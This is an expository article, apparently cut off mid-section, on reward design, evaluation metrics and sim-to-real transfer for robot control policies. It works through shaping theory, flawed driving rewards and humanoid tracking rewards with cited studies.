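# Training rewards, evaluation metrics and whether a simulated policy's score holds in the real world

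## How policies are trained in simulation and tested on real systems

A control policy is a rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In much of current robotics, the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, a program scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers usually train the network in a physics simulator and then copy it onto a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

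The training reward is the signal that the learning algorithm maximises, usually a weighted sum of many terms. People judge the finished policy by an evaluation metric, which tends to be far simpler, such as the share of attempts that succeed. For example, a walking robot may earn reward in simulation for the height of its feet, the angle of its trunk and the smoothness of its joint movements, but when it is tested on a laboratory floor, researchers may record only whether it fell.

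### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the robot and its surroundings can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

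A policy, written π, chooses an action in each state. As it runs, it produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the discounted sum of those rewards is the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the process, including the starting state.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count in training. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of robot legs with 12 motorised joints to walk, run, jump, goose-step and climb stairs. Their policy makes 50 decisions a second with γ = 0.99, so a reward one second away counts for about 61% of its full value (0.99 to the power 50), and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. A test of whether the robot is still upright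 after a minute does not discount later outcomes in this way.

Their reward for walking is a weighted sum. Matching the commanded forward speed has a weight of 5, keeping the trunk level 3, and following a reference pattern of joint angles 2. Jerky actions have a weight of −0.01 and high motor torque −0.02 per leg. The policy also earns a separate reward for resembling recorded human motion.

A real robot never has access to the full state, only to noisy, incomplete camera images, joint angles and accelerometer readings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and a sensor model that maps states to observations. The policy must act on what it can infer from past readings. If the sensors gave the full state without noise,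 as they can in simulation, this model would reduce to the ordinary one.

Some policies learn by imitation, without a reward. They train on recordings of a person steering the robot, and the learning algorithm minimises the difference between the network's actions and the person's. Many vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, start this way. The approach is growing fast. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 54 use reinforcement learning in a simulator, but 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 train on demonstrations. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes VLA policies that first imitate demonstrations inside a simulator and then, optionally, go through reinforcement learning there.

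### Why training happens in simulators

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained a walking policy on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, collecting 24 decisions from each robot before every network update, for up to about 40,000 updates. The total is up to 3.9 billion decisions, or roughly two and a half years of continuous walking for a single robot. Simulators that run on graphics processors greatly shorten the time this takes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids in 15 minutes on one graphics card.

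Training in simulation is also safer, because simulated falls do no harm. An untrained policy makes a robot flail, and a humanoid that falls thousands of times on a real floor will break itself or hurt someone.

When a policy is trained on a physical robot, a person or machine has to reset the robot after every failed attempt, and some instrument has to supply the reward. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observed that systems which learned on physical robots relied on added instrumentation for resets, for estimating the state and for computing the reward. In a simulator, each of these functions takes a few lines of code. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid learns on a treadmill while a robot arm with a force sensor holds it up and gradually withdraws its support. The system registers a failure when the torso tips too far or the sensor reads a large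 sideways or forward force, and the arm then lifts the humanoid for another try.

### Where simulator and robot differ

A simulator approximates the real system. Da and colleagues sort its errors by the part of the decision process they affect: observation, action, transition or reward.

Observations differ between simulation and hardware because a simulator can provide values that the robot's sensors cannot. The walking policy of Wu and colleagues receives the exact velocity of the robot's body during training. The physical robot cannot measure this directly, so the engineers set the three velocity inputs to zero on hardware. The network has to infer the velocity from its other inputs, which include 21 consecutive observations covering about 0.4 seconds.

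Actions differ between simulation and reality because real motors are imperfect. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model a motor that produces the requested torque immediately and in exact proportion to the command. A real motor lags behind the command, and the play between its gear teeth adds further delay and error. These delays and errors affect fast movements most.

The transition function contains the simulator's physics, and contact is the hardest part to model. To save computing time, simulators commonly reduce contact between two bodies to a few points with a simplified law of friction. Real fingertips and objects deform, and friction varies with sliding speed, so a grasp that holds in the simulator may slip on the robot.

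Reward is the least obvious of the four, since the designer writes the reward function and could in principle use the same one everywhere. But the function may depend on information that only the simulator has. A simulator records every collision exactly, for example, and a reward term or stopping rule can use that record, which the real robot lacks. *Robot Trains Robot* addresses this problem with a treadmill that follows the humanoid's walking speed, and the reward uses the treadmill's speed. Da and colleagues add that researchers tend to design rewards around the simulator they have, so the reward can leave out situations that occur only in the real world.

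These errors interact. A late motor command changes the next state, which changes the next camera image, and the policy then has to respond to an image that may never have appeared in training.

### Preparing a policy for the real robot

Aljalbout and colleagues say that replicating reality exactly in a simulator is unachievable and also unnecessary, because a policy can still transfer if it tolerates the differences between the two. The most common way to build in that tolerance is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics or appearance during training. The algorithm then maximises the average of J(π) over many simulator settings ξ.

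The ranges can be wide. Wu and colleagues choose a random friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5, make the body up to 2 kg lighter or 5 kg heavier, weaken the motors to as little as 70% of nominal strength for walking, delay the actions by a random number of time steps, and push the robot every ten seconds. For policies that work from camera images, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* varies the background, the camera, the lighting and the table.

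Too much randomisation can make a policy worse. *FADA* (2026), a method for adapting humanoid controllers, describes randomisation as standard in the field but warns that broad ranges often produce an overly cautious policy that suits many simulated robots and is not specialised to the real one. *ZEST* (2026), a paper on athletic movements, reports that too much variability can push policies towards either caution or aggression, and it varies the masses of the robot's parts only slightly. Randomisation also makes "score in simulation" ambiguous, because a policy can have one score in the nominal simulator and a lower one averaged over the randomised versions. A reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

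A second technique is to train with privileged information, which means quantities that are exact in simulation but that the real system cannot measure, or measures poorly, such as friction, contact forces and an object's precise position. Training can use these quantities even though the deployed policy cannot depend on them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, which estimates future return and helps to improve the policy. The critic is not needed after training, so it can use privileged inputs. Wu and colleagues give their critic the friction coefficients, the pushes applied to the robot, the foot contacts and 187 measurements of terrain height.

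Alternatively, engineers train a "teacher" policy on privileged information, then train a "student" policy that has only cameras and joint sensors to reproduce the teacher's actions. Abuelsamen counts 23 papers that do this among the 113 hand papers.

Researchers call transfer zero-shot when the finished policy goes onto the robot without further training. Wu and colleagues deploy all five of their gaits this way. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* uses the term to mean that training includes no real-world demonstrations. Seo and colleagues describe ordinary practice as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on hardware, discover a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again until the policy is reliable. So the final policy may have had no training on real data and still depend heavily on real-world tests, because engineers used earlier failures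 on the robot to correct the simulator.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation runs the trained policy repeatedly and summarises the results. Each complete run is called a rollout. To interpret the results, readers need to know the starting conditions, the number of rollouts, the metric, and the rule that ends a rollout.

Starting conditions include the robot's pose, object placement, lighting, camera position and anything else that may affect the outcome. A simulator can restore all of them exactly. It can also begin from states that no laboratory could set up, such as an object at a precise position with a preset velocity. On hardware, a person puts the objects back by hand, perhaps using marks on the table or a transparent overlay of an earlier photograph.

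Small changes in test conditions can greatly affect a policy's score. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy five times from each of five starting arrangements. It succeeded in 18 of 25 rollouts, including every rollout from three of the arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, they retested the policy from four of the five arrangements. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from those four, but now it failed all eight, including those from arrangements where it had never failed before. The researchers suspected a shift in the surroundings, which they could detect only because they had kept the starting arrangements fixed.

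The fewer rollouts a result is based on, the more it depends on chance. Simulated rollouts are easy to run, but real ones take staff time. Only 70 of the 113 papers that Abuelsamen covers state how many trials their success rates are based on. Wu and colleagues report an "estimated" success rate of 95% for walking without giving the number of rollouts.

Success rate, the number of successful rollouts divided by the total, is the most common metric, and it needs a definition of success that two observers would apply in the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink. It poured the ice, hesitated with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them counted this as a failure and the third as a success. They advise writing the criterion beforehand and not telling the evaluator which policy is running.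 *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used this kind of blind testing, randomised the order of the policies and gave each policy the same starting conditions.

The rule for ending an episode gets less attention than it deserves. In training, Seo and colleagues stop a simulated episode when any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground, or after 20 seconds. In a test, the rule helps determine what counts as success. Abuelsamen cites one grasping paper that requires the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another that accepts half a second in simulation. In one study of turning objects within the hand, the rollout ends when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal, and the researchers measure the error at that point.

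A policy can be tested without the full real system. Da and colleagues describe two cheaper substitutes: a scaled-down physical setting, such as a closed track for a self-driving car, and a second simulator, often more realistic than the one used for training. Both are safer than full deployment but somewhat less realistic.

When a policy is trained on a reward but evaluated with a different metric, three questions arise. Why do the two differ? How does the difference affect the measured sim-to-real gap, which is the policy's score in simulation minus its score on the real system under the same metric? And how far does a score hold outside the conditions of the test that produced it?

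## Training reward, evaluation metric and intended objective

An engineer's intended objective might be for a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that write reward functions automatically, gives a training reward for this task with one part for reaching the cube, one for lifting it and one for keeping it up. The evaluation metric is the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts score 0.8. A robot that drops the cube after one second in every attempt can collect plenty of reward for reaching and lifting but still score zero on the metric.

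G is the return of a single rollout, and J_R(π) is policy π's average return under a training reward R. An evaluation metric M also gives each policy a number, M(π), such as its success rate. Either number can be used to rank policies. Doubling every reward changes J_R but doesn't change the ranking. A problem arises when policy A ranks above policy B by J_R but below it by M. This can happen even in a perfect simulator with unlimited rollouts, because J_R and M measure different things.

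The intended objective also ranks policies, at least where the designer has a clear preference, but nobody has a formula for it. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a formula for driving would have to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently. Official metrics cover much less. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which depends only on the distance driven and how often the automatic mode switched off or a safety driver took over.

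### A puck-pushing reward

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal near the edge of a table. At each step the reward is

r = −‖gripper − puck‖² − ‖puck − goal‖² + 1[puck within 2.5 cm of goal] − 1[puck off the table]

The first two terms are squared distances in metres. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the physical arm, the researchers counted solved trials instead. A policy copied directly from the simulator solved none of six trials. Their method, which trains exploration policies in the simulator and then learns the task on the robot, solved all six.

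Two hypothetical policies, A and B, each push a puck towards a goal in episodes of 50 steps (the paper's own episodes last 45). Policy A shoves the puck quickly. In 60% of episodes the puck reaches the goal after 10 steps and stays there for the other 40, and in the rest it never reaches the goal. Policy B pushes slowly and always gets the puck to the goal, but only after 35 steps, which leaves 15 steps there. A's average bonus is 0.6 × 40 = 24, and B's is 15. If success means that the puck is at the goal when the episode ends, A succeeds in 60% of episodes and B in all of them. Maximising this reward would therefore favour A, even though an evaluator who counts successes would choose B.

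The distance penalties are too small to change this. If the puck stays within 30 cm of the goal and the gripper within 10 cm of the puck, the two penalties total at most 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 per step, or 5 per episode. Even if A incurred the full penalty and B incurred none, A would lead by 19 to 15. A also leads with discounting, since the paper's discount factor of 0.99 reduces the bonuses to about 18 for A and 10 for B.

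The penalty for leaving the table could reverse the order. Suppose A fails by knocking the puck to the floor, and the episode continues with a penalty of 1 point for every remaining step. A leads by 9 points per episode on average and fails in 40% of episodes, so 9 / 0.4 = 22.5 such steps per failure would cancel its lead. If the puck spends 23 steps on the floor in each failed episode, B has the higher return as well. The success rate is 60% either way, because a near miss and a puck on the floor both count as failures.

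Which policy is better depends on what the designer wants. B is better if the puck must be in place at the end of every attempt. If another machine collects the puck after 20 steps, A is better, because it has the puck ready 60% of the time and B never does.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Much of the mismatch between training reward and success rate comes from rewarding every step. A reward given only for finishing the task would track the success rate more closely, but a learner that starts with random movements may never finish the task and so never get a reward to learn from. Engineers therefore add shaping terms, which reward signs of progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best.

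The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, for instance minus the squared distance from puck to goal. A move from state s to state s' then earns, on top of the original reward,

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with higher potential pays, and moving back costs roughly as much.

The proof adds up these terms along a rollout. A reward at step t has weight γ^t, so the first three steps contribute

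γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the list. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

Σ γ^t F = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the rollout goes on forever and Φ stays within fixed limits, γ^T shrinks the first term to nothing. The average return under the shaped reward is then

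J_(R+F)(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The robot is in its starting state before it takes any action, so the subtracted amount is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy has the highest return.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the potential-based form is necessary: unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added term may make a worse policy look best. This caused some well-known failures of shaping. In a common one, which Knox and colleagues illustrate, the agent moves in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly and never reaches the goal. Potential-based shaping gives the agent no incentive to do this.

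Most practical reward terms do not have this form. In the puck example, if the puck starts 30 cm from the goal and stays there forever, the published distance penalty subtracts 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 9 with γ = 0.99. If the arm gets the puck to the goal in one step, the total is only 0.09. The penalty therefore gives speed and accuracy more weight than they had before. With Φ equal to minus the squared distance, potential-based shaping adds a total of 0.09 in both cases, all at once if the arm moves the puck to the goal and in small amounts over time if it does nothing.

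Penalties on torque or jerky movement, which engineers add to make a policy usable on hardware, cannot take the potential-based form either, because they depend on the action and Φ depends only on the state. A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes a finished reward R, to which the designer adds F. A typical robotics reward is one weighted sum, and nobody has marked which terms describe the task and which are there only to help learning.

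### What happens to imperfect policies

The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns optimal policies, and trained policies are almost never optimal. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to the ranking of imperfect policies. That ranking also stays the same, because every policy loses the same amount of expected return, if the task has no time limit and all the policies start from the same distribution of states.

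Shaping does change the policies' scores. If two policies have returns of 8 and 10, and E[Φ(s₀)] is −20, their returns after shaping are 28 and 30. The first policy's return rises from 80% of the second's to 93%, although neither policy has improved.

The order of policies can also change when those conditions don't hold. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if two policies start from different distributions of states, some potential function reverses their order. A time limit can also reverse the order, because the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on the state in which the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is still about 0.61 after 50 steps. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every episode removes this term.

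The theorem also does not predict which policy a limited amount of training will produce. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, considered learners that keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. A learner with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. Shaping of this kind is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and it shortens training if the guess is helpful or lengthens it if the guess is misleading. If training stops early, a learner that started with a helpful guess and one that started with a misleading guess will have different imperfect policies.

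### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should choose, given that the learner is limited. They separated the reward that the agent learns from and the "fitness" by which the designer judges the result, which here is the evaluation metric M. Write L(R) for the policy that a learner L produces when it trains on reward R. The optimal reward is then

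R* = arg max over R of E[M(L(R))]

The designer looks for the reward whose resulting policy scores best on M. How much reward that policy collects is irrelevant.

If the learner always found the best policy for any reward, no reward would work better than M itself. A real learner has limited experience and memory, so it may score higher on M when trained on a different reward. Singh and colleagues used a small grid world with food and water in the corners. In the version that Muslimani and colleagues describe, the designer counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10%. A reward for not being hungry gives no immediate credit for a trip to the water, so the agent has to discover by accident that drinking allows it to eat. An extra reward for not being thirsty could teach this sooner,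 even though the designer doesn't care about thirst. But if the designer gives this extra reward too much weight, the agent may stay by the water and go hungry.

Singh and colleagues searched for a reward by brute force, training an agent on every candidate in a set and keeping the reward whose agent achieved the most fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, later studied how to design rewards for "bounded agents". The argument depends on the bounds, because without them the problem has a trivial answer.

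A training reward that differs from the metric isn't necessarily a mistake. But R* depends on L, and therefore on the algorithm, the length of training and the simulator, so a reward that works well for one learner may work badly for another.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

To see how researchers choose rewards, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight sanity checks and reported counts for six of them.

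| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward use shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays best? | 13 of 19 papers clearly use shaping. Of the 8 among them that the team examined closely, none discusses a guarantee |
| Does it rank a crash below staying parked? | 7 of 9 rewards rank the crash higher |
| Does it tolerate only an acceptable risk? | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
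| Can a policy exploit a loophole in it? | No disasters. One racing car stayed near the middle of the track, at the expense of its racing line |
| Did the team tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper state the reward, discount factor, stopping rules and time step? | 1 of 10 does so thoroughly |

The remaining checks cover outcomes that the reward omits, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. A reward that fails the check on shaping, ranking, risk or loopholes has a flaw. Failing any of the other four is only a warning.

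To check how the rewards treat crashes, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards. A reward can wrongly score the crash above staying parked if the collision penalty is smaller than what the car earned for progress before crashing.

The check on risk needs a little algebra. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

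G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These values are in a sensible order. But driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 5/6 of trips succeed, so driving has the higher expected reward even for a car that crashes on almost one trip in six. On a 10 km route, Knox and colleagues' conversion puts this break-even point at one collision per 55 km. To raise it to one collision per 100,000 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 instead of 50.

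Under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk teenagers. That estimate is rough, but the gap would still be very large if it were off by a factor of a few. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, so real-road standards do not apply to it.

Designers have reason to keep collision penalties small, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and, under a huge penalty, may learn that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight on collisions and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, so that the final reward has the right tolerance for risk.

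Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found related problems in a wider set of driving papers. Many rewards give the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some use the damage from a collision, which a simulator can compute but is extremely hard to calculate on a real road. Others penalise lack of progress, so a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by driving into it. If the penalty is 0.1 for each step of waiting and 10 for a collision that ends the episode, crashing immediately is penalised less than waiting for more than 100 steps.

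### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written the reward as a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched its behaviour, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This probably explains why the review found no catastrophic loopholes, since a team would have noticed one and patched it. But the patch is fitted to the learner that the team was watching. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final policy for longer than the ones they tuned on, which gives it time to find behaviour that nobody saw during tuning. The reward also favours whichever algorithm the team used while tuning, which biases comparisons between algorithms.

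Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call it overfitting, meaning that the reward becomes over-engineered for a particular algorithm or set-up. Experienced practitioners struggled to write good rewards for the food and water world described above, although the world is tiny and the reward has only four weights. The walking reward of Wu and colleagues has more terms, and a humanoid is much harder to reason about than a grid. One response to the danger of using a tuned reward in new conditions is inverse reward design, which treats the written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

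In recent work, language models tune the reward function through iterative reward design. A model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions. A program trains a policy on each, scores the policies and returns the results to the model, which revises the best reward. In a run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, the Eureka method generated eight reward functions for a button-pressing task. All eight passed a code check, but after a million simulated steps, the policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts and the policy trained on the worst succeeded in none.

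This is the optimal reward problem again, with a language model in place of exhaustive search. Methods that use the evaluation metric as feedback search directly for a reward that raises the metric. Of 30 refinements to the search tested in the comparison, only four clearly improved the results, and they were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback and giving the model a longer history of earlier attempts.

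### Measuring agreement with a person

Trial and error needs a trained policy for every guess. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a cheaper check, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person looks at pairs of rollouts and says which of each pair is better, and a program computes which one the reward favours. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only under the person's judgment. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

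A fourth option in the driving example could be a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The four options form six pairs, and the reward orders the other five as most people would, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Because σ weights every pair equally, it can be fairly high even when the reward misorders the pair that determines whether a dangerous car is deployed.

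The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water world. With the coefficient, participants picked the reward that trained the better policy 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. The "expert" ranking of rollouts came from the evaluation metric, so the experiment shows only that the coefficient helps people match a reward to a known metric, which is easier than matching it to an unwritten intention.

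Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, came closer to the harder case. One of the researchers chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Another 11 practitioners, split into two groups, then tuned the reward's eight weights to match those preferences. Both groups could see the return of every clip, but only one saw the coefficient. Policies trained on that group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other group's. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors are about 20 percentage points each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient also saved little work, as participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

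### Whether a sound metric makes a flawed reward harmless

An engineer might reply that none of this matters much, because only the policy goes onto the robot. On this view, if a sound metric shows that the policy works, an odd reward makes no difference. The optimal reward problem supports this view, since it evaluates a reward only by the policy that results.

I think the engineer is mostly right about one finished policy under the test conditions. The success rate shows policy A's failures with the puck, regardless of its return.

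But the engineer can use a metric only to reject policy A. If training on the reward keeps producing A, there is no policy B to select, and the engineer has to change the reward and train again. After a few rounds, the reward has been adjusted to improve the metric, and faults that the metric doesn't detect can end up in the policy.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has some evidence that simulated robots can score well without behaving as intended. Two of the researchers watched rollouts and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another benchmark, a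 robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

This was a small study, and two raters helped to write the paper, so they are not ideal judges of naturalness. However, the force on the patient's arm does not depend on their opinion. The flaw in the walking score is not due to a quirk of learning, because two simple hand-written scripts, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, scored about as well as the learned policies.

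The engineer can correctly answer that these metrics were never sound, but this makes the reply much less useful, because a metric can rank ordinary policies sensibly and go wrong only when a search starts to produce strange ones. Engineers may therefore not learn that a metric is unsound until they have optimised against it.

Even a metric that measures exactly the right thing can miss rare failures. A car that crashes on one trip in six has a five in six chance of completing a single test drive and about a 16% chance of completing ten in a row. If the training reward tolerated that risk, a short test may not reveal it.

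A metric alone also gives little indication of what to fix. When a policy has a high return and a low success rate, the reward is probably at fault, because the learner did what was rewarded. When both are low, the learner may need more training or a better algorithm. Telling these cases apart requires both numbers, but only three of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely reported the return.

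## Why rewards are simplified for evaluation on hardware

In a simulator, engineers can easily report a policy's return alongside its success rate. On a physical robot, they often can't calculate the return, because some reward terms depend on quantities that the robot's sensors don't measure. Even when they can calculate the full training reward on hardware, they usually have good reasons to judge the policy by a simpler measure.

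### What a humanoid's reward contains

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, trained a humanoid to copy recorded human movements such as cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins. Their task reward compares parts of the robot's body with the recording in four ways: position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. Each comparison contributes

exp(−e/σ²)

where e is the mean squared error over the chosen body parts and σ is a typical size of error, which the researchers set by experiment. A perfect match earns 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the error grows. From the sum of the four, the researchers subtract only three penalties: for joints outside a safe range, for abrupt changes of action, and for collisions between the robot's own parts.

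*HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer reward of the same kind, gives the weight of every term, and divides the terms into tracking rewards and penalties. The table below sorts them more finely by purpose, which takes some judgment, and shows whether a humanoid could measure each one with joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. The "root" is the robot's base link, usually the pelvis.

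| Term | Weight | Purpose | Measurable on the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of key body parts relative to the root | 1 | Task | Approximately, from joint angles and the robot's dimensions |
| Orientation of key body parts | 1 | Task | Approximately, though the estimated heading drifts |
| Position of torso, wrists and ankles, with a tighter tolerance | 2 | Task | Approximately |
| Linear velocity of the root | 1 | Task | Not directly |
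| Angular velocity of the root | 1 | Task | Yes |
| Linear and angular velocity of key body parts | 1 each | Mostly shaping | Angular approximately, linear only with the root's velocity |
| Bonus for each step before the episode ends | 0.1 | Shaping | Partly: a fall is obvious, but the stopping rule also uses the pelvis's exact position |
| Change of action between steps | −0.2 | Regularisation | Yes, exactly |
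| Joint acceleration | −0.000001 | Regularisation | Roughly, from noisy velocity readings |
| Joint outside its limits | −10 | Regularisation | Yes |
| Undesired contact | −0.1 | Regularisation | Only with force sensors over the body |

The velocities of the body parts count as shaping here because a robot whose parts are in the right place at every moment must also be moving at the right speed. A perfect policy already satisfies these terms, but they help an imperfect one correct itself. Someone who cares about how a movement looks might reasonably call them task terms.

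The two position terms also cover different ranges of error. The ordinary term has a σ of 30 cm, and the tighter one 10 cm. If every body part is 30 cm out of place, the ordinary term still gives 0.37, while the tighter one gives about 0.0001. At 10 cm, they give 0.89 and 0.37. A policy early in training can therefore improve its reward from the ordinary term long before the tighter one makes a noticeable difference.

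Perfect tracking adds 8.1 points per step, and a single joint outside its limits subtracts 10. An average of 6 points per step could come from slightly inaccurate tracking with no violations, or from near-perfect tracking with a joint outside its limits on about a fifth of the steps. Chen and colleagues' main metric, the average position error of points on the body, is much easier to interpret.

### Terms that need privileged information

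Chen and colleagues list the precise states of the robot's links among the values that exist only in simulation, and most of their tracking terms depend on those states.

The root's linear velocity is often difficult to measure, and the walking robot of Wu and colleagues could not measure it either. An accelerometer measures changes in velocity, and small errors accumulate as software adds the changes up. Liao and colleagues allow engineers to leave linear velocity out of the policy's inputs, but an evaluator still needs a reliable velocity estimate to compute the return.

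Engineers could estimate the missing values, perhaps with cameras around the laboratory, but errors in the estimates would then affect the score. If a robot follows the recording perfectly but the estimated positions of its torso, wrists and ankles are each wrong by 3 cm along each of three axes, the squared error is 3 × 0.03² = 0.0027 square metres, and the tighter position term gives exp(−0.0027/0.1²) ≈ 0.76. The same movement would earn 1 in the simulator, so measurement error alone lowers the score for this term by about a quarter.

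Da and colleagues say that evaluators should calibrate a metric and apply it identically in simulation and reality. This is far easier for a metric that records whether the robot fell than for 12 reward terms, several of which depend on estimates.

### Terms that only help the learner

Shaping terms guide learning, so they have no use once training ends, as the winning entry in the 2021 Real Robot Challenge illustrates. In *Real Robot Challenge* (2021), the organisers describe giving teams remote access to three-fingered robots and a simulator with the same software interface. Teams had to do well in the simulator before they could use the robots.

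McCarthy, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to make the robot carry a cube through a sequence of target positions. They trained in simulation with two rewards, one for horizontal position and one for height:

r_xy = 0 if the cube is within 2 cm of its horizontal target, otherwise −1

r_z = −20 × height error if the cube is too low, or −10 × height error if it is too high

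The height error is in metres. The penalty per step is 0.8 for a cube 4 cm too low and 0.4 for one 4 cm too high. The researchers chose this asymmetry to encourage lifting.

The horizontal reward suited the researchers' learning method, hindsight experience replay. After an attempt, the algorithm recalculates the reward as if a position the cube did reach had been the target, so an attempt that missed its target can still teach the policy how to reach another one. The researchers replaced only the horizontal target because the cube is nearly always on the floor early in training. Replaced heights would mostly have been floor level, and the height reward would then have penalized the robot for lifting the cube.

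The official score was simpler:

score = −Σ (½ · e_xy/d_xy + ½ · e_z/d_z)

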